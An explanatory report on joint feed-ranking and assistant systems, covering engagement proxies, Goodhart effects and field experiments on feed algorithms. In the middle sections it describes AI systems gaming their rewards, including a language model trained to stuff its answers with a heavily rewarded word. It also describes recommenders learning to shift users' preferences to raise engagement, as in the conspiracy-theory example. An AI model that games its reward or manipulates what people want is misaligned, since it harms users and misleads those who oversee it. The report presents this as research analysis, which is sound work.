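# Generative assistants and feed ranking under one platform: how they interact, what can go wrong and how to audit them

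## How feeds are ranked, how assistants are trained and where they meet

A social media feed is the stream of posts a person sees on opening an app such as Facebook, X or LinkedIn. Feed ranking is the process of choosing and ordering those posts, usually by predicting how the person will react to each one. A generative assistant, such as Meta AI or X's Grok, answers questions, writes text, makes images or carries out tasks in conversation with a user.

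Some companies now run a feed ranker and an assistant for the same people. In October 2025, Meta said that more than a billion people used Meta AI each month (Meta, 2025). *A Code-Level Audit of X* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling investors that the company was "working on merging" language models with the recommendation systems behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). A feed ranker and an assistant form a joint system when they belong to one company and share users, data, models or targets.

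### Ranking a feed

The large platforms rank their feeds in much the same way. They gather candidate posts, predict how the user would react to each, combine the predictions into one score per post, and then filter the list and mix in other material.

Gathering posts has to take little computation, because no company can run a large model over billions of posts in the moment before a feed loads. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the time available as a few hundred milliseconds. On X, this stage collects about 1,700 posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers, according to Bekavac and Mayer's study of the code that the company released in 2025. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, mentions a lightweight model that picks about 500 posts for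 full scoring from those shared by friends, groups and followed Pages. Finding suitable posts by strangers takes a different technique. The code that X released in May 2026 turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and retrieves the posts whose embeddings best match the user's.

Next, a machine-learning model estimates the probability of several separate reactions to each candidate. The reactions a platform records, such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time, are together called engagement. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists several predictions, including how long the user will look at a post, whether they will like it or share it privately, and whether they will take a screenshot. Hertel and colleagues describe a LinkedIn model that takes a sequence of up to 1,000 posts recently shown to a member, along with the member's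 response to each, and estimates how the member would respond to each new candidate.

Most of a feed algorithm's predictions about what an individual user will engage with are wrong. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the algorithm recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 primer by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan attributes this to how hard people are to predict. Over millions of users, the same imprecise predictions are good enough to identify posts that will do well.

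The predictions then go into a weighted sum:

score(user, post) = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(reaction i, if this user sees this post)

Here P is the predicted probability of a reaction and w is its weight, or how much the company counts that reaction for or against a post. Likes and shares have positive weights. In the formula that X published, blocking or muting the author and reporting the post have negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower.

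The weights matter as much as the predictions. In the invented example below, a like has a weight of 1 and a report has a weight of −20, and only the weight of a reply changes.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Political complaint | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

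Changing the weights changes whether the photo or the complaint ranks higher, even though the users and posts stay the same. Engineers choose these weights. In 2018 Facebook introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions". According to the Knight First Amendment Institute primer's reconstruction, the score multiplied the predicted probability of each interaction, such as a like or a comment, by a hand-set weight, added the results and then adjusted the total for how close the user was to the person posting. YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them until 2012, when it switched to expected viewing time because so many thumbnails were misleading.

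Companies rank posts by engagement because they can measure it immediately for every post. A company may want revenue, contented users or a healthier public debate, but it has no good way to trace any of these back to showing one person a particular post. So it uses engagement as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what it wants.

Platforms rarely rank posts by the weighted sum of predicted reactions alone. *Recommended Selves* (2026) calls that sum the core ranking algorithm and distinguishes it from the full algorithm, which also uses estimates of whether a post belongs to a category such as clickbait, low-quality news or the work of a fake account. Making those estimates requires a classifier that judges content, which can be a language model.

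The final stage applies rules to the scored list. X's 2025 code also applies some rules before scoring, dropping duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the user has already seen. After scoring, it can lower the rank of posts from accounts the user does not follow, remove material flagged as unsafe and insert advertisements. Meta also mixes formats on Facebook so that a user does not get several videos in a row.

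Users' interactions with the finished feed become data for later training. Hertel and colleagues report that LinkedIn updates its ranking models every day on new interactions. In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) point out that the system collects reactions only to the posts it has shown, so its earlier rankings affect its later training. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data that later trains it or a partner system.

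### Training an assistant

An assistant begins as a language model trained to predict the next piece of a text. Developers collect vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. In pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the one that actually came next more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

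Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may add three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that it also reproduces the falsehoods and abuse in its training text. Developers correct these problems in two stages of further training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts the next word, but the texts are now examples of an instruction followed by a good response.

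The other stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's rankings of several answers to the same request. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on thousands of these rankings until it can score any answer by how much people would probably like it. The assistant then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant's parameters so that its answers score higher. The score is the reward signal, which is the quantity that training pushes a model to increase.

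Ratings can also come from software that checks whether mathematics and programming answers are right, or from another language model that judges answers against written principles. Developers now also generate training examples from documents that set out how a model should behave, though human feedback remains central, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude.

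The reward signal and the feed's score are both single numbers that stand for something more complicated. A ranker computes new scores whenever someone opens the app, while the reward is used during training to adjust the assistant's parameters, which are normally fixed by the time a user types a question.

An assistant can still adapt to the person it is talking to, because the company controls what goes into the model along with the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access, filters and other software. That software typically places written instructions before the user's message to set the assistant's tone and limits. It can also supply search results or notes from earlier conversations. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) gives the example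 of a user who asks for breakfast ideas and, when Meta AI suggests an omelette, replies that they are vegan. Meta AI can store that fact and use it in later recipe suggestions.

Platform data can therefore affect an assistant's answers in two ways. It may have been used in training, where it helped shape the parameters that serve every user, or the software may fetch it while answering one person. A user can delete a stored memory but has no comparable way to remove a post from a trained model.

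### Where the two systems meet

Five links can join a feed ranker to an assistant. A company may have one of them in place or all five.

1. **The assistant's model labels or ranks posts.** A bakery announces a sale, the language model marks the post as spam, and the bakery's followers never see it. A judgement of this kind is a model label. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code can attach 13 Grok annotations to each post and remove posts that Grok flags as spam, violent, gory or adult. These functions are off by default in the released code, and the release does not include the settings X uses in production. For the ranker in its 2026 release, X adapted the published code of Grok-1, an early Grok language model, to predict reactions to posts.

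2. **The assistant's output appears as posts.** Someone asks the assistant for a picture of their dog in a spacesuit and shares it, and their friends find it in their feeds. Generated content is text, images or video that a generative model made, and it can reach a feed through a user, through the company or from the assistant's own account. Once there, it competes for a place like any other post.

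3. **Conversations inform the feed.** A person chats with the assistant about hiking and later sees posts from hiking groups and advertisements for boots. That is the illustration in Digital Watch's *Meta to use AI interactions for content and ad recommendations*, which covers a policy that Meta put into effect on 16 December 2025.

4. **Behaviour on the feed informs the assistant's answers.** A parent who has been watching clips of country singers asks what the family could do at the weekend, and the assistant suggests a country concert nearby. Meta used this example in January 2025, when it introduced such personalisation in the United States and Canada. The assistant can also draw on what other people post: in its app description, Meta advertises answers that tap into what people are sharing on Instagram, Facebook and Threads.

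5. **Posts and reactions become training data.** A diner publishes a restaurant review, and the next version of the assistant trains on it. Meta trains its models on adults' public posts and on conversations with Meta AI, according to Thurrott's *Meta Will Start Using Interactions With Meta AI for Ad Targeting*. The information that Facebook's policy allows it to collect from those conversations includes the feedback users give the assistant, as Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* records. Likes and viewing time on the feed could serve as training data too, but neither account mentions that use.

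The evidence for these links comes mostly from company announcements, policies and released code. These documents can show that a link exists, or that a company has given itself permission to use one, but they give little idea of how strong the link is. For example, we can't tell from Meta's announcement whether one conversation about hiking changes two posts in a feed or twenty.

Links can also form a loop. The person who asked about hiking sees hiking posts and lingers on them, so the platform records hiking as an interest in their profile. The assistant then suggests a walking holiday, and the person asks about that. This kind of loop needs both the third and fourth links, so it cannot arise in a feed or an assistant working alone.

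A stand-alone chatbot is not connected to a feed. Its developer may train it on users' ratings and give it a memory, and it can flatter or mislead its users, but its conversations do not determine which posts they see afterwards. Research on these chatbots therefore applies to only the assistant half of a system that combines an assistant with a feed.

Carrying generated posts also does not make a feed part of a joint system. If a user makes a video with one company's tool and uploads it to another company's platform, the ranker treats it like any other video. The toolmaker does not see who watched to the end, and the platform has no assistant of its own that could learn from that data. When one company owns both the tool and the feed, it can use the viewing figures to adjust what the tool produces.

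Many rankers also contain a language model that does not converse with users. LinkedIn uses a small one to turn members' profiles into embeddings, and Hertel and colleagues found that these improved predictions most for members with little history on the feed. Without an assistant, such a feed is not a joint system, but research on it still bears on the first link. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025), writing from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, argue in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* that some harms come from combining a recommender with a generative model, and that developers are less likely to anticipate these than the familiar ones. They classify possible harms and propose causes, but they do not measure how often the harms occur or cover conversational systems.

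## How the two objectives can conflict or reinforce each other

A company can define a feed ranker's score and an assistant's reward signal separately. It might rank posts by predicted viewing time while training its assistant to solve people's problems. It might also judge both systems by one target, such as total minutes in the app. Whether a shared target harms users depends on how closely it tracks the benefit they get from their time in the app.

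### One question, two answers

Suppose someone opens a social media app and asks its assistant how to stop a tap dripping. Answer A explains the repair in one minute, and the person closes the app. Answer B takes three minutes to read and ends with a row of home-repair videos, which lead to six minutes of scrolling. Suppose also that A gets the tap fixed for 90 people in 100 and B for only 80, because some get distracted.

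| Target | Answer A | Answer B | Which wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90% | 80% | A |
| Minutes with the assistant | 1 | 3 | B |
| Minutes in the app | 1 | 9 | B |
| Long-term retention | Higher if people return to what helped them | Higher if people return out of habit | Either |

A stand-alone chatbot trained to maximise minutes would also choose B, but B's advantage would be only two minutes. In a joint system the advantage grows to eight minutes, because the assistant's reward also includes time spent scrolling.

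To see whether B harms the user, we need to know what the scrolling is worth. Suppose a working tap is worth ten minutes of the person's time, and a minute of scrolling is worth s minutes of whatever they would otherwise be doing. Then, in minutes:

benefit of A = 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

benefit of B = 0.8 × 10 − 3 + 6 × (s − 1) = 5 + 6 × (s − 1)

B is better for the user only if s is above 1.5. If the videos are idle filler and s is 0.5, B's benefit is 2, compared with 8 for A. If the videos also teach the person to fix a leaking shower, s might be 2, and B's benefit is 11. A system that maximizes minutes in the app chooses B in both cases, which leaves the user worse off than A would in the first case and better off in the second.

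Retention, meaning whether the person still uses the app months later, is a better target if people come back to whatever served them well, because optimizing for it then favors the answer with the higher benefit. If they come back out of habit, it can favor B even when the scrolling is a waste of time. Counting minutes over a whole month doesn't solve the problem either. B brings nine times as many minutes per visit as A, so A scores higher only if the person comes back more than nine times as often.

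A shared target can also make both systems more useful. If the company judged them by whether people said a week later that their time had been well spent, the assistant would score higher for pointing people to helpful videos, and the ranker for having those videos ready to show.

### Engagement as a proxy

A company can make the wrong choice even if it cares only about its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a feed run by a platform that wants to benefit people but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post, the impulsive side goes straight on to the next one with probability p, whatever the reflective side wants. The researchers call p "moreishness", by analogy with potato chips.

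The reflective side gets an average value v from each post while it is still interested, and after each post it stays interested with probability q. Time spent on a post has a cost W, the value of spending that time elsewhere. If the person opens the app at all, then:

expected posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the posts the person wanted to see. The second part covers those they went on viewing after they'd had enough. Here are some results with v = 3 and W = 1:

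| Lasting interest (q) | Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose a user views two posts per session. The platform can double that number by making its content stay interesting for longer, which doubles the benefit, or by making it harder to stop viewing, which halves the benefit. Session length is the same in both cases.

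If p rises above 0.8, the benefit turns negative and the person stops opening the app, so viewing drops from six posts to none. A platform that raises moreishness to maximise engagement will therefore stop just below 0.8, where the user gains almost nothing from the app but has no reason to quit. In this model, the risk of losing users only stops the platform from making them worse off than they would be without the app, and only if they judge their own benefit correctly.

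Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, the more engaging content must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per post. Their example of the second case is a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done, much like answer B. Engagement is a good proxy for benefit when none of the content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

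They also suggest ways for a platform to find out which situation it is in. It can ask people how long they meant to stay and compare that with how long they did. It can count how many people open the app, since longer sessions among fewer visitors are a bad sign. It can also insert breaks and see who leaves. Field experiments are needed to measure how moreish real feeds are. An assistant could add to the problem, because a reply followed immediately by a row of videos may work like autoplay, giving the user's reflective side fewer chances to stop.

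### Choosing from more candidates

The damage a faulty proxy does also depends on how many candidates the system can choose from. Suppose a ranker must pick one of N posts using only their scores. Each score is the sum of the post's true value to the user and an error. The value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

Since value and error vary equally, half of any score is value on average. The expected top score among N posts is √2 × m, where m is the expected largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The chosen post's expected value is half of that, or m/√2, which is 1.09 for N = 10 (m = 1.54) and 2.29 for N = 1,000 (m = 3.24). Its expected error is just as large, so its score overstates its value, but the user still gains from the wider selection.

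The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the values stay as before, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x².

| Posts to choose from | Score, normal error | Value, normal error | Score, heavy-tailed error | Value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
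| 10 | 2.2 | 1.09 | about 6 | about 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.77 | about 18 | about 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.29 | about 56 | about 0.08 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, the largest error among 1,000 posts is typically around 40, while the highest value is about 3. The top-scoring post ranks first because of its error, and its value is close to that of a post picked at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. When errors are independent of value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected value of items scoring above a threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises. If the errors are instead sufficiently light-tailed and value has no upper limit, expected value keeps growing. The paper also simulates choices from up to 65,536 candidates. With normal errors, value rose steadily as the number of candidates grew. With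 moderately heavy-tailed errors, value peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates and then declined in five of six cases.

Independence is a strong assumption. If engagement is hard to predict for mediocre posts but easy to predict for very good and very bad ones, mediocre posts can get the highest scores by luck alone, even when the errors are normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues give a similar numerical example where stricter selection brings the expected value back to zero.

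Generating posts is like ranking with a very large N. A feed ranker can choose only from existing posts, while a generative model can make a thousand versions of one video, and training it on the scores pushes it towards videos that nobody would have posted. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible inputs to the reward models they studied at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰. Training doesn't try them one by one, but it can reach outputs that a search through existing posts would never find.

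Choosing from many candidates can be good for users. If the errors are normal, choosing from a million would raise the expected value to about 3.4, but if they are heavy-tailed, the generator learns to produce the errors. Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small language model on a reward with an artificial, heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". Midway through training, the model still wrote reasonable text but used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word.

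Developers usually penalise an assistant during training for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The penalty may not help if scoring errors are heavy-tailed, because the model can then raise its average score a lot through very rare outputs. If one answer in 100,000 is overscored by a million points, the average rises by ten while almost every answer stays the same.

It isn't clear how heavy the tails are in practice. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested gave scores mostly consistent with light tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that, for a class of rewards whose tails thin out faster than those in the table above, picking the best of n answers avoids the severe failure that training with a penalty can produce. Feeds may be more exposed to heavy-tailed errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an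 application to value alignment* (2024) argues that feedback loops between a recommender and its users could create them, though the argument is theoretical and not based on measurements of any platform.

### A tighter loop between observing and influencing

Generation widens the choice of content and also lets a system respond more closely to what it has just learned about someone. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) compares feeds with conversational assistants. Both observe a person, infer something about them, adapt what they present and observe the response. If someone lingers on a post, a feed might choose another one like it. If someone objects to an assistant's advice, the assistant can write a new argument that answers the objection.

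The researchers call this closer connection "feedback-loop tightening" and attribute it to four features of assistants:

- Generation lets the assistant change the content itself, including its emphasis and its arguments.
- Semantic inference lets it use what people say about their goals, relationships and fears, where a feed would have to guess from clicks.
- Persistent memory, where a user has it enabled, carries those details into later conversations.
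- Universality means that the same assistant may help with work, shopping and emotional problems, so it can use something learned in one setting in another.

An assistant can also ask questions instead of waiting for a person to reveal something. Li and colleagues present all this as a hypothesis about what the design makes possible. They don't claim to have shown that assistants influence people more than feeds do.

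They also stress that the risk depends on the system's objective and on how it uses the information. Suppose someone tells an assistant that they are afraid of losing their job. The assistant can use that fear to give more considerate advice, or to keep the person talking. In a joint system, the disclosure could also affect the feed. A ranker maximising viewing time might show alarming posts about layoffs, and the person's reactions could then shape the assistant's next reply. If the ranker were instead optimised for whether the person found work, it could use the same disclosure to show job advertisements and posts from former colleagues.

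### When the system changes what people want

The models so far treat people's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a system can change them. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into a believer who wants more. The first exposure scores −100 because he dislikes it, and each later one scores +100 because he now wants it. A system that maximises the total of these scores will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The paper argues that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement implicitly pursue this kind of objective.

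A system that considered only the next step would leave Bob alone. It would also choose clickbait, which gets a click but later loses the person's trust. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A retention target for the two answers about the tap has the same drawback as a longer horizon. It discourages B if wasted time drives people away, but it also rewards a system for giving people a lasting desire to scroll.

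*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured this incentive for a feed alone, in a simulation with artificial users whose tastes changed with what they saw. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. Judged by the users' original tastes, however, the long-term recommender's choices scored −0.08 and the short-term one's scored 1.99.

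The researchers then trained a long-term recommender that also had to suit users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed if shown random content. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the score by original tastes rose to 6.21. They had designed the simulation so that shifting users' tastes would raise engagement. The simulation shows that a recommender can learn to shift tastes, but not how often real recommenders do.

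People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, so protecting their original preferences isn't enough. The 2024 paper compares eight possible objectives and finds flaws in all of them. Serving only someone's initial preferences can trap them in those preferences. A stricter rule would allow the system to act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would be at least as well off as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy that satisfies this rule is to do nothing.

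### What a conversation can tell a ranker

The same features that make an assistant influential could also make a feed better. A click doesn't show whether someone was glad they clicked, but in conversation a person can say they want local news without the arguments, or that they're trying to stop reading about their ex. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults in the United States, had participants design news feeds for imagined people with stated values. Its findings suggest that ranking by stated preferences could complement engagement ranking and make users more satisfied.

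People often find it hard to describe the feed they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "articulation gap". For example, someone who asks for funny posts may not have thought about how much sarcasm they can stand. The researchers built a language-model interviewer that asks users what the feed is for, which topics belong in it and which qualities make a post welcome or unwelcome. A language model then uses the resulting description to filter and rank real posts from the social network Bluesky.

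In their experiment, 400 people first described a feed on their own. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to be interviewed or to write a fuller description alone, with similar instructions. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the original and 23% were neutral. Among those who wrote alone, preferences were split almost evenly. Feeds based on the interview also had more posts that people wanted and fewer that they didn't, and the interview didn't significantly increase mental effort or frustration.

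This is direct evidence that a conversational model and a feed can work well together. But it comes from a research tool with no advertising to sell, so it doesn't show what a company would do with the same interview if the company also wanted more viewing time.

Stated preferences are also a proxy for what users want. Users of *Bonsai* (2025), another tool for describing a feed in plain language, found some preferences difficult or uncomfortable to put into words and wanted to point to example posts instead. Some already felt in full control of their engagement-ranked feeds. *Compass* (2026) also notes that communicating preferences accurately is still hard.

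A model can also infer things from a conversation that the person never said. Herlihy and colleagues cite research in which a conversational recommender built on a language model tended to suggest cheaper restaurants when a user's name was associated with the Black community.

### How the company earns its money

When a company needs people to renew a subscription, it can have less incentive to increase viewing time. A subscriber pays the same for a one-minute answer as for a nine-minute visit, and the longer visit uses more computing.

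Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feed earns one cent in advertising for each minute of scrolling and that a subscription to the assistant costs $10 a month. Over 20 visits, the scrolling that follows answers like B earns $1.20. Answers like A earn more if they raise the probability of renewal by more than 12 percentage points. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models a similar choice, in which a company decides for each question whether to include advertising, given that the user may leave or later subscribe.

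In the model of *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), strong advertising income can benefit users broadly when the ads only mildly degrade the assistant's answers. When the degradation is severe, the users who value quality most can end up worse off, even if everyone gets the best available model. Slightly tightening a limit on advertising raises the combined welfare of users and the company only when the degradation is extreme, because the tighter limit also reduces the company's profit.

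A fee on completed purchases would reward an assistant for finishing a task quickly. It would also reward recommending unnecessary purchases, such as a new tap when the old one needs only a washer.

In a joint system, users who subscribe to the assistant still see ads in the feed. The company still earns money from the six minutes of scrolling after answer B, so the subscription protects the user only if the company gives renewals more weight than scrolling time when it trains the assistant.

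## Experiments on feeds ranked for engagement

In theory, ranking a feed by engagement can fill it with posts that hold people's attention without doing them any good. Researchers have tested whether this happens on real feeds and whether the ranking changes people's political views. Most of this work concerns politics in the United States, and all of it studies feeds without an assistant for participants to talk to.

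The researchers often give effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people or posts vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.1 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to the 54th percentile, and a rise of 0.5 SD moves them to the 69th.

### What engagement ranking selects

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the person, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order.

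| Measure | Engagement-ranked tweets compared with the most recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
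| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

People slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but they preferred the chronological ones when the tweets were political. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. Engagement was therefore a poor proxy for what people said they wanted from political tweets.

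Every participant rated tweets from both feeds, rather than being randomly assigned to use one of them over time. The study shows which tweets the ranking selected and how people reacted to each one, but not whether those reactions lasted.

The researchers also built a third feed for each reader from the same 20 or so tweets, keeping the ten that the reader most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in the engagement-based feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

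An assistant that asks people what they want in their feeds, like the interviewer that Popowski and colleagues built, could therefore make a feed both calmer and more one-sided. The effect might be weaker on a real platform, which has far more than 20 posts to choose from, possibly including civil ones from the other side.

A randomised experiment on Bluesky found a similar effect. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. They assigned each person to a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed, or a feed that showed less from very frequent posters, fewer toxic posts and more constructive discussion. The engagement-based feed had about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern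 University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026).

People on the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. After the election, people on the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those on the engagement-based one.

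Brady's team wrote the rankers, so they knew what each one optimised. Their result suggests that ranking posts by predicted engagement is enough to increase outrage, whatever else a company wants from its feed. The result should therefore apply to the feed in a joint system if the company still ranks posts this way. However, Bluesky's users lean left and may react differently from users of other platforms.

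### Switching an algorithm on or off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default feeds to chronological ones. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Related experiments that limited reshared posts or showed people less content from like-minded sources also found no effect on polarisation.

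The chronological-feed experiment tested only what happens when people who are used to an algorithm stop using it, so these results are weaker evidence than they seemed that feed algorithms have little political influence. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both switching from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one and switching the other way.

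In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of these feeds for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, so some participants had to switch while others kept their existing feed. In the final survey, 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

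| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 77% | 82% | 81% | 79% |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 23% | 22% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33% | 41% | 41% | 40% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8% | 12% | 10% | 10% |

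Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on a combined index. Switching it off moved them by 0.02 SD, which was not statistically significant. About 3,760 people started on the algorithmic feed and only about 1,200 on the chronological one, so a shortage of participants does not explain the weaker result.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies partly in whom people follow. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they later returned to a chronological feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts by political activists (27% against 21%) and of conservative posts (17% against 15%), and a smaller share of posts from news outlets (11% against 27%).

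The researchers checked this by comparing the chronological feeds of people who had started without the algorithm. Conservative accounts produced about 24% of the posts in these feeds for people the experiment had moved to the algorithmic feed, and about 15% for people who had never switched. Earlier algorithmic ranking can therefore affect what a chronological feed shows.

The researchers did not randomly assign people to the feeds they had before the experiment. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences changed the results little, but the two groups may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as how much they like to be in control. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change in views.

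The 2023 experiments tested an earlier system. X has since built Grok into its labelling, moderation and ranking, as Bekavac and Mayer describe. The asymmetry could still matter for a joint system. If people follow accounts that an assistant recommends, removing the assistant will not undo those follows. A company that removed it for long-standing users and saw no change therefore could not conclude that the assistant never had an effect.

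### Moving hostile posts up or down

Replacing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed only the position of hostile political posts. They measured affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the opposing party) during the 2024 presidential campaign.

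The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the X feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Hostile posts made up about 11% of what people saw before the intervention.

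After three days with the normal feed, the extension spent seven days moving hostile posts down for some people and adding them for others. Each treatment had its own control group. The study's 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gives these results on scales from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
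|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, surveyed in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, surveyed in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The 95% confidence intervals for warmth barely exclude zero. They run from 0.2 to 4.1 when the feed showed fewer hostile posts and from −4.8 to −0.2 when it showed more. The changes in emotion did not appear in the survey after the experiment. The effects were about equally large in both directions, even though one treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the other raised it by only 23%. Adding a few hostile posts may matter more than removing the same number, but the intervals are too wide to tell.

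In the preprint, neither treatment significantly changed how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things. People liked and reposted slightly less often when their feeds had fewer hostile posts, so a larger study might find a small reduction in engagement.

Of the field experiments, this one is the closest to a company using its assistant's model to label posts. People's feelings changed even though they never talked to the model. The researchers chose labels meant to protect democracy, but a company could choose different ones or move the same posts in the opposite direction in the feed.

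Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried a similar approach with more people and for longer. They assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, for up to six months around the 2024 election. Two alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Of the other three, one added news from 95 credible sources, one replaced political posts with posts likely to interest both parties, and one replaced them with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties.

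Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. Adding news had the largest estimated effect (0.044 SD), followed by promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones (0.042 SD), but the study could not establish which of the five alternatives worked best.

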